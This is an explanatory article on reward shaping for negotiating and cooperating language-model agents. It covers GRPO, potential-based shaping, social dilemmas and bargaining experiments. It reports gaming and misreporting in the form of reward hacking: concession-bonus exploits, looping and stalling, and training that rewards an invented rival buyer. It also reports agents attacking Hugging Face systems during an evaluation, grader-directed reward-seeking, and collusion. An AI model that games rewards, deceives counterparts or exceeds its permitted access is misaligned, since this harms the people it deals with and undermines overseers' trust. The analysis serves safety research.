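# Reward shaping for language-model agents that negotiate or work together

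## How does a reward reach a language-model agent, and what changes when there are several agents?

Reward shaping means changing the score that a learning system trains on in order to steer what it learns. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a number for how well it did, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers more often. AI developers now train large language models (LLMs) this way, and much of that training goes into agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an LLM agent as a language model inside software that runs a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. When companies let their agents deal with each other, the outcome one agent observes is often another agent's reply.

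For example, two LLM agents might negotiate the price of 1 kg of rice. The seller's agent may not go below $1.00, the buyer's may not go above $2.00, and neither knows the other's limit. If they settle at $1.30, the seller gains $0.30 and the buyer gains $0.70. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

Suppose a developer trains each agent with an own-gain reward, where a reward is the number that training tries to raise. The seller's reward is the price minus $1.00, and the buyer's is $2.00 minus the price. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next based on what it has seen. It covers, for example, what to offer after a bid of $1.10, when to bluff and when to give up. In an LLM agent, the policy is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each next word is.

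Welfare is the sum of all the agents' gains. In the rice example, the price determines how much each agent gains, but welfare is $1.00 at any price between the two limits because each extra cent for the seller is a cent less for the buyer. Without a sale, welfare is zero, so hard bargaining that loses the sale hurts both agents.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In a simplified version of the haggling, each agent writes down one price, and the sale goes ahead at the buyer's price if it is at least the seller's. Both writing $1.50 is an equilibrium, because a seller who asks for more loses the sale and a buyer who offers more just pays more. The same is true if both write $1.05 or both write $1.95. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome for both agents. If the seller writes $2.50 and the buyer writes $0.50, there is no sale, but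 neither can gain by changing its price alone, because either would have to trade at a loss to make the sale happen.

Researchers already train bargaining models on rewards much like these. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) scores a seller by its profit divided by the profit it would make at the list price, so a sale at the list price scores 1. In one example, the product cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. Before training, the seller model accepted $19.00 from one buyer, for a reward of 0.25/16.24, or about 0.015. It never approached another buyer whose hidden budget was $40.11.

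### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers usually frame this as a decision problem. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward is typically a single number given when the text ends, and zero before then. When an agent negotiates, the text also contains the other side's messages, but usually not the other side's reasoning. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, each model reasons in private and its opponent sees only the public messages and offers.

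The reward value can come from a model trained on human preferences, from another language model acting as judge, or from a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct. A fixed rule suits bargaining because a program can compute the seller's gain from the agreed price and the seller's limit. Researchers call a reward from a fixed rule "verifiable", which means only that a program can check the score, and the score may not measure what the developer cares about.

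Shaping can make that worse. Suppose a developer wants a seller that compromises, and adds a bonus of $0.05 for every concession. The seller can now open at $9.00 and come down a cent at a time. By $1.50 it has made 750 concessions and collected $37.50 in bonuses, while selling the bag of rice could earn it at most a dollar. This is reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Yang and colleagues describe a boat-racing program that kept circling a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race. They also warn that each added shaping term gives the policy one more thing to exploit.

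How does a score change the weights? The usual answer today is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which, with its many variants, Yang and colleagues describe as the default for language models. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that second model and uses the average score of a group of attempts as the yardstick. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts at each question. Four are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the seller's agent haggle four times from the same starting point:

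| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at $1.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.45 |
| Sold at $1.40 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.45 |
| Sold at $1.60 | 0.60 | +0.30 | +1.34 |
| No sale | 0.00 | −0.30 | −1.34 |

The group mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.224. The advantage is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, which lowers the top advantage to 1.16. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention as one that affects the estimate. Training then shifts the weights so that the tokens in the $1.40 and $1.60 attempts become more likely in their context and the tokens in the other two become less likely. Advantages further from zero cause larger changes. A clipping rule removes the benefit of moving any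 token's probability too far in one round, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The changed model produces new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The $1.20 sale made money, but training pushes the model away from it because it fell below the group's average. As the average rises, training starts to discourage deals it once encouraged. Every token in an attempt also receives the same advantage. If the seller reached $1.60 by inventing a rival buyer, the invention gets the same +1.34 as the honest sentences around it, so training reinforces the lie even if nobody intended that. Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is called credit assignment, and it is already difficult with one agent.

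*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages in groups whose scores barely differ. Suppose the four sales had closed at $1.49, $1.50, $1.50 and $1.51. The best attempt would get an advantage of +1.41, slightly more than the $1.60 sale got in the table, even though it beat the average by only one cent. Yang and colleagues report that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division for a similar reason. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

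### Three routes for an objective

The agent doesn't need to read about its reward in this procedure. Training uses the score to update the agent's weights, so the seller could become a hard bargainer even if its prompt never mentioned profit.

An objective can also be stated in the prompt of a model that has already been trained, for example by telling it that it is a seller who must maximise profit. This doesn't change the weights, so the model's response depends on what its earlier training taught it about sellers and profit. Or the objective can reach the agent through what it sees while it works, such as a running score after each sale or messages from other agents.

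Experiments that train a model on a reward support different conclusions from experiments that state a goal in the prompt. To learn what a training reward causes, a researcher can train copies of one model on rewards that differ in a single respect and compare the results, ideally over several runs because training is noisy. An experiment with a stated goal shows how a particular model behaves under a particular instruction, which is useful because people deploy agents with such instructions. But if a seller told to pursue profit lies, the lying may come from sales talk in the text the model learned from or from an earlier round of training, and the experiment cannot show which. If the seller is honest, that does not show that training on profit would be safe.

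Researchers disagree about what scores do when they appear in the prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a task repeatedly, each time showing them all their earlier answers with a number labelled as the reward. The answers improved on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics, with no change to the weights, and performance dropped when the researchers left the reward out. They concluded that a form of reinforcement learning takes place inside the prompt.

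Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested that conclusion more strictly. They kept the past attempts in the prompt but reversed the scores, so that the best attempts had the worst scores. A system learning from the scores should have done badly, but performance improved almost as much as with true scores. Using random scores or none at all also made little difference. In a further test on coding problems, with a fixed set of past attempts, true scores beat all three alternatives (random scores, reversed scores and no past attempts) in only 14 of 360 pairings of a problem with a model. Exposure to past attempts did matter. Showing one model its earlier programs raised the share of its outputs that repeated one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%.

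The reversal is the better experiment because it separates the effect of the score from that of the examples shown with it. However, the two teams used different models. Kwon and colleagues also never showed more than ten past attempts at once, so larger models with longer memories may make more use of the numbers. Neither team studied bargaining. For now, an agent's improvement when it is shown its own profit is poor evidence of what training on profit would do.

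Messages from other agents can also influence behaviour. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. One agent cited "peers doing it" in its written reasoning as grounds for continuing. It is hard to judge how much the peers contributed because, as Anderson notes, agents would probably have found the hidden message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

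The line between a training reward and a stated goal can blur, because a model that has been through a lot of reinforcement learning may come to aim at whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes a way to detect this. A model that starts writing code in a certain style after learning that graders like it might be trying to raise its score, or it might assume that users like the style too. The method therefore gives the model conflicting beliefs about what the grader favours and what the user wants, and checks which belief its behaviour follows. If a model does aim at the grader's reward, a line in the prompt about scoring may trigger habits it learned in training. An experiment that changes only the prompt would then partly measure the effects of earlier training rewards, which the researcher may not know.

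### Several learners at once

When only one agent is learning, the other side of the negotiation can be a fixed program. Several learning agents need a more general description, which game theorists call a Markov game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses it for LLM agents. A Markov game has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions available in each state. A joint action consists of one action from every agent. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action, and another rule gives the probability of each starting state. Each agent has its own reward function, which depends on the state and every agent's action.

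Agent *j* tries to raise its expected return, which is the average, over the ways the game can go, of r_j(s₀, a₀) + γ·r_j(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r_j(s₂, a₂) and so on. Here s is the state, a is the joint action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because a includes every agent's action, each agent's return depends on every agent's policy.

GRPO can be used to train several agents with some adjustment. Piche and colleagues update each agent's policy separately, using that agent's own advantages. Every turn in a conversation creates a new prompt, so sampling a group of replies at each turn of a long conversation would take too much compute. Instead, they run several complete games from the same random starting conditions and compare an agent's return in one game with its average return in the others.

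They also try replacing each agent's own reward with the sum of all the agents' rewards. For the rice, this turns (price − 1.00) and (2.00 − price) into a reward of exactly 1.00 for both agents at any agreed price. The agents then have no reason to haggle, and they lose reward only if they fail to trade. This is a good solution if one developer controls both agents and cares about welfare. But it might not satisfy the owner of the rice, who wanted a good price, and in an open market no one can impose such a reward on both sides.

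More fundamentally, each agent's learning changes the problem the others face. Say the seller's policy is to hold out for $1.60, and early in training the buyer accepts this half the time, so the seller's expected gain is $0.30. The buyer then learns to refuse anything above $1.40, and the seller's expected gain falls to zero even though its weights haven't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can shift while its own policy stays fixed, because the others have updated theirs. The advantages that pushed the seller towards $1.60 were correct only against the buyer's earlier policy. The seller now learns to lower its price, and the buyer responds by learning to push for an even lower one.

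Standard proofs that reinforcement learning converges assume an environment with fixed rules, and the presence of other learning agents breaks that assumption. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the moving target problem, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that agents can end up adapting to each other in an endless cycle. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that treat the others as a fixed part of the environment may never converge, outside some special cases, but they often perform acceptably in practice. Self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, does not remove the difficulty, because every update changes both the agent and the copies it trains against.

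### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

How much harm this does depends on how the agents' interests relate. Their interests are shared when all the agents rank the possible outcomes identically, as when a team reward gives every member the same score. They are opposed when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Most interactions are mixed. In the rice negotiation, for example, the two agents want different prices, but both want a sale.

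Two agents with the same instructions can have conflicting interests, for example when each is told to pursue its own profit. Among cases where interests partly align and partly conflict, researchers pay most attention to social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if they all do so. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by how far the agents' objectives agree and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

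Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite having the same goal. In one experiment, two models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle, but special training had taught one to pull over to the right and the other to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training.

Their broad definition of conflict covers any outcome in a mixed situation that could have been better for some agent without being worse for another. By this definition, agents that fish a shared lake until the stock collapses are in conflict, even if they are never hostile to each other. The rice traders are also in conflict when they miss a deal that both could have accepted.

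Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, and its most familiar examples are in markets. After many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues deliberately allow for collusion without provable intent, since an algorithm may learn that high prices are profitable.

Fixing the first two failures requires more cooperation and fixing collusion requires less, so it is risky to train cooperation as a general habit. Two rice sellers who both hold out for $1.95 are cooperating very well, and an own-gain reward contains no term for the buyer who pays that price. Anderson sees the same tension in how AI companies now prepare agents to work in groups. OpenAI believes that training agents to serve under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another in the Hugging Face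 attack. Competitive training might instead produce exploitative agents, and rewarding agents by their share of a joint result might teach them to exaggerate that share. Much of this is conjecture, because the companies have published little about how they train agents together.

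## When does an added reward leave the agents' best strategies unchanged?

Suppose two LLM agents are drafting a contract with three clauses. Signing it earns each agent a reward of 10, but early in training they rarely get that far, so the developer also gives each agent +1 whenever the two agree on a clause. They can reopen a clause without penalty. With no time limit, they score most by agreeing on a clause, reopening it, agreeing on it again and never signing. Stalling can still score more under a time limit. Say the talks end after 40 moves, and agreeing, reopening and signing take one move each. Agents that agree on three clauses and sign score 13 each. Agents that stall can fit in 21 agreements and 18 reopenings, sign on the last move and score 31 each.

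Similarly, a program learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because its developers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It earned reward on part of every lap (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses that avoid this problem. The designer chooses a potential, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives its ordinary reward plus

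F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The designer may choose any Φ, and the best policies with the bonus will be exactly the best policies without it.

To see why, add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to a last state s_T, discounting each one as training does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

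The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same cancellation happens at every intermediate state, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because the episode starts at s₀. If the designer also sets Φ to zero at every state where an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected return then shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

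For the contract, let Φ be the number of agreed clauses and let γ be 1. Agreeing on a clause then adds 1 to the reward, and reopening it subtracts 1. Signing a draft with three agreed clauses ends the episode and takes Φ from 3 to zero, so that step subtracts 3.

| What the agents do | Ordinary reward | Bonus of +1 per agreement | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree three clauses and sign | 10 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
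| Stall for 39 moves, then sign | 10 | 21 | 21 − 18 − 3 = 0 |
| Agree two clauses and walk away | 0 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The bonus has to be taken back when the agents succeed, because otherwise they would gain by padding the contract. Suppose a fourth clause lowers each agent's ordinary reward from 10 to 9.50. If the agents kept the bonus, each one's total would still rise from 13 to 13.50. The bonus also has to be taken back when the agents walk away or the conversation hits its length limit, or they could collect it without signing anything.

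The bonus has to use the same discount factor as training. If training uses γ = 0.9 but the bonus is simply Φ(s′) − Φ(s), an agent gains 1 for agreeing a clause and loses only 0.9, after discounting, for reopening it on the next move, so it gains reward each time it repeats the cycle. Developers of language models seldom face this problem because, as Yang and colleagues report, nearly all of them set γ to 1.

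A bonus that always adds up to the same constant is still useful because it rewards a good move when the learner makes it, rather than later. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several methods that learn by estimating the value of each action, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting with Φ built into those estimates. The ideal potential is therefore the true value of each state, which is the return an agent can expect from there if it plays as well as possible. Klassen notes that learning would then be easy. A designer who knew those values would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice Φ is a rough guess.

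Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, could make an inferior policy optimal. Other bonuses may still be harmless, but their form alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Several agents

With several learners, there may be no single best policy, so Devlin and Kudenko (2011) studied equilibria instead. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, they proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has a different potential or only some agents have one. Their proof holds the other agents' policies fixed. By the telescoping argument, the bonus then shifts the remaining agent's return by the same constant whatever policy it follows, so the bonus doesn't affect which changes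 of policy would raise that return. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result by another route and added the converse, that for any bonus of another form, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes.

The agents may still learn a different equilibrium than they would without the bonus. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small game for two simple learning programs. The first agent chooses between a safe route, with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks *a* or *b*, and they get 10 if the picks match and −10 if they differ. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so are both ways of matching.

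Without a bonus, the agents learned to take the risky route and match 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, while one that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0% and led the agents to settle on the safe route. They never settled on mismatching, because it was not an equilibrium and no potential could turn it into one. The researchers also tried bonuses that were not potential-based, including one of 30 for reaching the mismatch. Those agents did learn to mismatch, because the bonus of 30 outweighed the loss of 10.

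### Why a social dilemma survives

The guarantee applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones. Suppose each of the two agents drafting the contract knows of a fault in what its company is offering and can disclose or hide it. The table gives one agent's payoff in each case. Setting Φ to −2 at the start and zero at the end produces a potential-based bonus that adds 2 to the payoff in every outcome.

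| This agent / other agent | Payoff | With a potential-based bonus | With +3 for disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses / discloses | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Hides / discloses | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Discloses / hides | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Hides / hides | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the original game, hiding gives an agent 2 more than disclosing if the other agent discloses, and 1 more if the other agent hides. Both agents therefore hide and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both disclosed. The potential-based bonus raises all four rewards by the same amount, so both still hide. Giving a high potential to the state in which both have disclosed doesn't change this, because the agents lose the bonus when the episode ends.

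The +3 reward for disclosing removes the dilemma because disclosing is now better whatever the other agent does. It can do this because it doesn't meet the conditions that guarantee the equilibria stay the same, and no reward meant to change the equilibria can meet them.

A potential can be more useful when the same agents meet repeatedly. Cooperation may then be one of several equilibria, for example if each agent cooperates only as long as the other does. A good potential can make the cooperative equilibrium easier to find. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent with a shaped reward led one without to joint behaviour with a higher average reward.

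### Bonuses that developers actually use

Most bonuses in LLM training do not have this form. Yang and colleagues list extra rewards for suitable length, correct format, style, grammar and step-by-step progress. A format reward that depends on the finished text cannot be potential-based, because Φ must be zero for every finished text. That may be fine if the developer wants well-formatted text for its own sake, because the format is then part of the goal. Problems are more likely when the developer rewards something only because it usually leads to success.

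Tool use is a common example. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an LLM agent 1 for success and −1 for failure, plus 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total of 1, and 0.1 for correct format. The cap is meant to stop the agent from making meaningless calls just to collect the reward. It limits the extra reward, but at full strength a success with ten calls still scores 2.1, compared with 1.3 for a success with two. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards an agent for making the tool calls in a reference solution. It acknowledges that this encourages extra calls, since each one is another chance of a match, and so adds a penalty for calls beyond a budget. Removing that penalty lowered the combined result on three benchmarks by about nine points.

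In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller that decides when an LLM agent should, for example, look something up, check its work, revise or submit, while the language model stays fixed. They prove that a bonus for an action such as checking can change which policy is best, because the controller may start to check when there is no need. They avoided such bonuses and rewarded the controller only for the quality of the final result, which still rose by 18.2 percentage points on an adapted customer-service benchmark. However, the controller learned from recorded attempts that included successful ones, and agents that have never signed a contract have no such examples.

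A bonus for closing a deal carries the same kind of risk, since an agent will accept any loss smaller than the bonus.

Language models now write reward programs too. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that Text2Reward and Eureka, two well-known systems of this kind, don't guarantee that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged, so a mistake by the language model can change it. The paper recommends turning the model's feedback into a potential or explicitly justifying any other choice.

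### Testing the incentives and repairing them

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) instead let a language model write rewards of any form, measured what those rewards encouraged and had the model fix the faults. Their main test was a layout of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a counter separates two cooks, so that one has to pass ingredients to the other. A correct soup contains three onions and earns 20 points, split equally.

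The game's built-in bonuses go to whichever cook acts: 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish at a useful moment and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. The last bonus applies even if the soup is worthless. Agents trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were wrong, and 386 contained a single onion.

The repair began with a diagnostic program that the researchers had fixed in advance. It replayed recorded moments of the game twice, once with a cook acting and once with the cook standing still, and compared the rewards. The comparison showed that cooks were being rewarded for useless soups. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the measurements, rewrote the reward program and tested its changes in short training runs. The version that led to the most points in the actual game became the starting point for the next round.

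The language model removed the bad incentive by penalising the agents for starting or collecting a wrong soup. They stopped making wrong soups but made no correct ones either, so they scored zero. The next version gave both cooks a share of the credit for placing ingredients and added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early, and the score rose to 110.7. A further version also credited the supplier when the other cook collected a correct soup, and the score reached 128.7.

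Those scores come from single runs during development. In five fresh training runs, the final reward averaged 87.2 points, compared with 65.6 for a hand-written reward, 65.1 for a reward from a procedure modelled on Eureka, and 37.3 for one from the same language model without the diagnostic. The 95% interval for the advantage over the hand-written reward is wide, from −8.8 to 50.3, so the advantage could be due to chance. With twice as much training, the lead over the Eureka-style reward shrank to 4.9 points. In another kitchen layout, the language model did almost as well without the diagnostic (372.1) as with it (380.4). Urgun and Gungor ran each search for a reward only once, so it is hard to know how reliably the method finds a good one.

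Their test of who gets the credit is more convincing. They kept the bonuses and the team's total the same but gave the credit for each event to the cook who performed it. With the repaired reward, they reassigned only the credit for placing ingredients. The score fell in every run, to an average of 0.4 with both the hand-written reward and the repaired one. With the repaired reward, useful ingredient placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the supplier stopped supplying. The supplier would still have received half the points for any correct soup, so cooperation remained worthwhile, but the agents probably made too few correct soups to learn this. Agents rewarded only for correct soups scored zero.

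The agents in these experiments were small neural networks with two layers of 128 units and no prior knowledge of soup. The language model only wrote their rewards. An LLM agent might make a correct soup on its first try, in which case it would need no bonus for placing onions. The results are therefore stronger evidence about tasks in which success is rare at the start than about LLM agents in general.

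A third task, in which two agents must meet at the same piece of food to collect it, offers a rough check on the theorem. The hand-written reward resembles a potential-based bonus because it depends on the change in an agent's distance to the nearest food. As the theory suggests, the agents learned faster with it but ended up no better. They scored 0.664 out of 1 with it and 0.704 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The diagnostic showed that the hand-written reward often encouraged an agent to approach its own nearest food while the team moved further from food that both could reach. The repaired reward fixed this and averaged 0.882, although the theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the best strategies unchanged.

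### What the guarantee is worth for language models

The theorem still applies when an LLM agent's state is a whole conversation. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) uses potentials that depend on the entire history before each action, with the usual conditions on the discount and the last state. The potential Φ could be the number of agreed clauses, or another model's estimate of the current draft's value. An agent that persuades that model to overrate a draft would gain nothing overall, because it loses the inflated bonus at the end. Negotiators also see only part of the state, such as their own limits and reasoning. Devlin and Kudenko expect the result to hold in this case if each agent's potential depends only on what that agent observes.

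A judge whose estimates change is a bigger problem. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the guarantee requires a fixed potential, and that a language model breaks it by repeatedly adjusting the potential's weights. But Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* had already extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning. Both can be right, because the terms in the telescoping sum cancel as long as the number subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same number that was added when it arrived. If a judge values a clause at 1 when the agents agree to it and at 0.4 when they reopen it, each cycle of agreeing and reopening earns them 0.6. The developer can prevent this by storing the first estimate and using it both times.

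The training method matters even more. Under ordinary GRPO, a correct potential-based bonus has no effect. GRPO compares each attempt's total score with the group's average. All the attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so the bonus adds the same constant to each score, and subtracting the average removes it. If a progress bonus does change what the agents learn under this method, it has changed the objective they are trained on.

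A developer benefits from a potential only if the training method scores each turn by the rewards that follow it. With γ = 1, the bonus changes that score to the later reward minus the potential at that turn. If the judge valued a draft at 8 but the agent ended up with 6, the turn the agent took from that draft scores −2. A good potential can therefore help identify during training where the talks went wrong.

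The theorem about best policies is still relevant even though LLM training stops well short of the optimum, because the constant shift applies to every policy. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best one without the bonus also falls 0.5 short with it. The same holds for equilibria. If an agent could gain 0.1 by changing only its own policy without the bonus, it could still gain exactly 0.1 with it.

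But the theorem does not determine which policy training will reach. Developers start from a model that already favours some behaviours, penalise it for moving too far from that starting point and stop after a limited number of updates, so a bonus that changes the early steps may well change the final model. With several learners, even unlimited training may not undo a bad start. When the potential favoured mismatching, Devlin and Kudenko's agents settled on the safe route within about 10,000 episodes and were still taking it after 100,000, because neither could do better by changing its policy alone.

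## What do negotiators learn when they are paid for their own gains?

A seller that pursues only its own gain can waste welfare without telling a single lie. Suppose it has one item, which cost it $1.00, and names one price that the buyer can accept or refuse. The seller doesn't know what the item is worth to the buyer, only that any value from $0 to $2.00 is equally likely. At a price of p, the chance that the buyer accepts is (2 − p)/2, so an own-gain reward averages

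(p − 1)(2 − p)/2

This is highest at p = $1.50. The seller then makes a sale a quarter of the time and gains $0.125 on average.

A sale creates welfare whenever the buyer values the item at more than $1.00. At $1.50, the most profitable price, the seller loses every buyer who values it between $1.00 and $1.50. Average welfare at price p is (1 − (p − 1)²)/4, which is $0.25 at $1.00 and $0.1875 at $1.50. Charging $1.50 therefore loses a quarter of the possible welfare.

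A developer might try to fix this by adding a bonus b to the reward for every closed deal. The seller then maximises (p − 1 + b)(2 − p)/2, so its best price falls to (3 − b)/2.

| Bonus | Best price | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain, without the bonus | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.50 | 25% | $0.125 | $0.188 |
| 0.50 | $1.25 | 37.5% | $0.094 | $0.234 |
| 1.00 | $1.00 | 50% | $0 | $0.250 |
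| 1.50 | $0.75 | 62.5% | −$0.156 | $0.234 |

A bonus of 1.00 maximizes welfare but leaves the seller's owner with no profit. At 1.50, the agent sells below cost, sometimes to buyers who value the item at less than it cost. An owner might accept a bonus of 0.50, which recovers three quarters of the lost welfare and reduces profit by a quarter. The right bonus also depends on how much buyers value the item. If their values ran up to $4.00, bringing the price down to cost would take a bonus of 3.00, and a bonus of 1.00 would leave the price at $2.00.

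If the buyer in this example could speak, it would gain by understating how much it values the item. Convincing the seller that no buyer values the item at more than $1.50 would lower the price from $1.50 to $1.25.

### When a bad deal costs nothing

A reward can encourage bad deals without any explicit bonus. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 to bargain over consumer goods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In about a third of their scenarios, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal.

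Part of the reward was the agent's share of the available gain, from 0 to 1. Walking away and making a deal at a loss both scored 0 on this part. Under such a rule, the seller in the example could sell its $1.00 item for $0.75 and score 0 instead of −0.25.

The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 with GRPO. Imitation made them accept fewer deals. The share of worthwhile deals that the 14B seller closed fell from 97.3% to 49.3%, and GRPO raised it to 99.0%. In scenarios where no good deal existed, the 8B seller agreed to one 4.0% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation, and 4.0% after GRPO, or 6.5% against a model it had not met in training. The 14B seller almost never made this mistake at any stage.

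Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the models learned to hold out for good terms from imitation and to close deals from GRPO. The 14B seller earned more reward by closing more often. After imitation, it made so few deals that its average gain was at most about 0.34 of what was available, compared with about 0.40 after GRPO.

The 8B buyer doesn't fit this account. After imitation, it captured 40.8% of the gain in the 69.8% of negotiations it closed, or about 28% averaged over all negotiations. After GRPO, it captured 20.4% and closed no more deals, so its average gain at least halved. The other parts of the reward may explain the drop. The reward gave up to 1.5 points for well-formed tool calls and consistent offers, but only 1 point for the gain. An agent lost consistency points if, for example, it accepted an offer worse than one it had already rejected. An agent that accepts early has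 rejected few offers, so it is unlikely to fail this check.

### A buyer that learned to open low

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a reward that does penalise bad deals. If a buyer with budget B agrees to pay a price P for a product that cost the seller C, its reward is

R = (B − P)/|B − C|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Ending without a deal scores 0. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any deal scores below 0, so the buyer does better to leave. An offer above the budget, or one in the wrong format, ends the negotiation with a score of −1.

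The trained buyer was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software stopped it from selling below cost. For one bottle of cologne, the buyer's budget was $56.00 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and offered its full $56 on the second turn, for a reward of zero. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and closed the deal at that price. Its reward was 0.79, which is the $26.00 it saved divided by the $32.76 gap between its budget and the seller's cost.

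The buyer did not improve steadily. Each of the 60 training steps used 512 negotiations, and the researchers divide them into four phases:

- In steps 0 to 12, the buyer's opening offers fell sharply and it won a larger share of the gain.
- In steps 12 to 20, its offers were so low that talks dragged on and sellers refused. The share of deals closed reached its lowest point.
- In steps 20 to 30, it opened slightly higher and the deals returned.
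- In steps 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but it still closed about 90% of possible deals, in longer conversations.

The researchers attribute the last phase to better persuasion. They may be right, but the buyer trained against a seller that never changed, so it could have learned how quickly that seller gives way. Testing how much the words matter would require keeping the trained buyer's offers and replacing its messages with neutral ones.

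On products not used in training, the buyer's average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77. As the buyer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.40 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, scored 0.34. Those larger models were only prompted, so the comparison is mainly between training a model for a task and prompting it to do the task. Training the buyer on its own gain also raised welfare here. The trained buyer closed 92% of possible deals, compared with 73% for the untrained one, partly because the untrained buyer often exceeded its budget.

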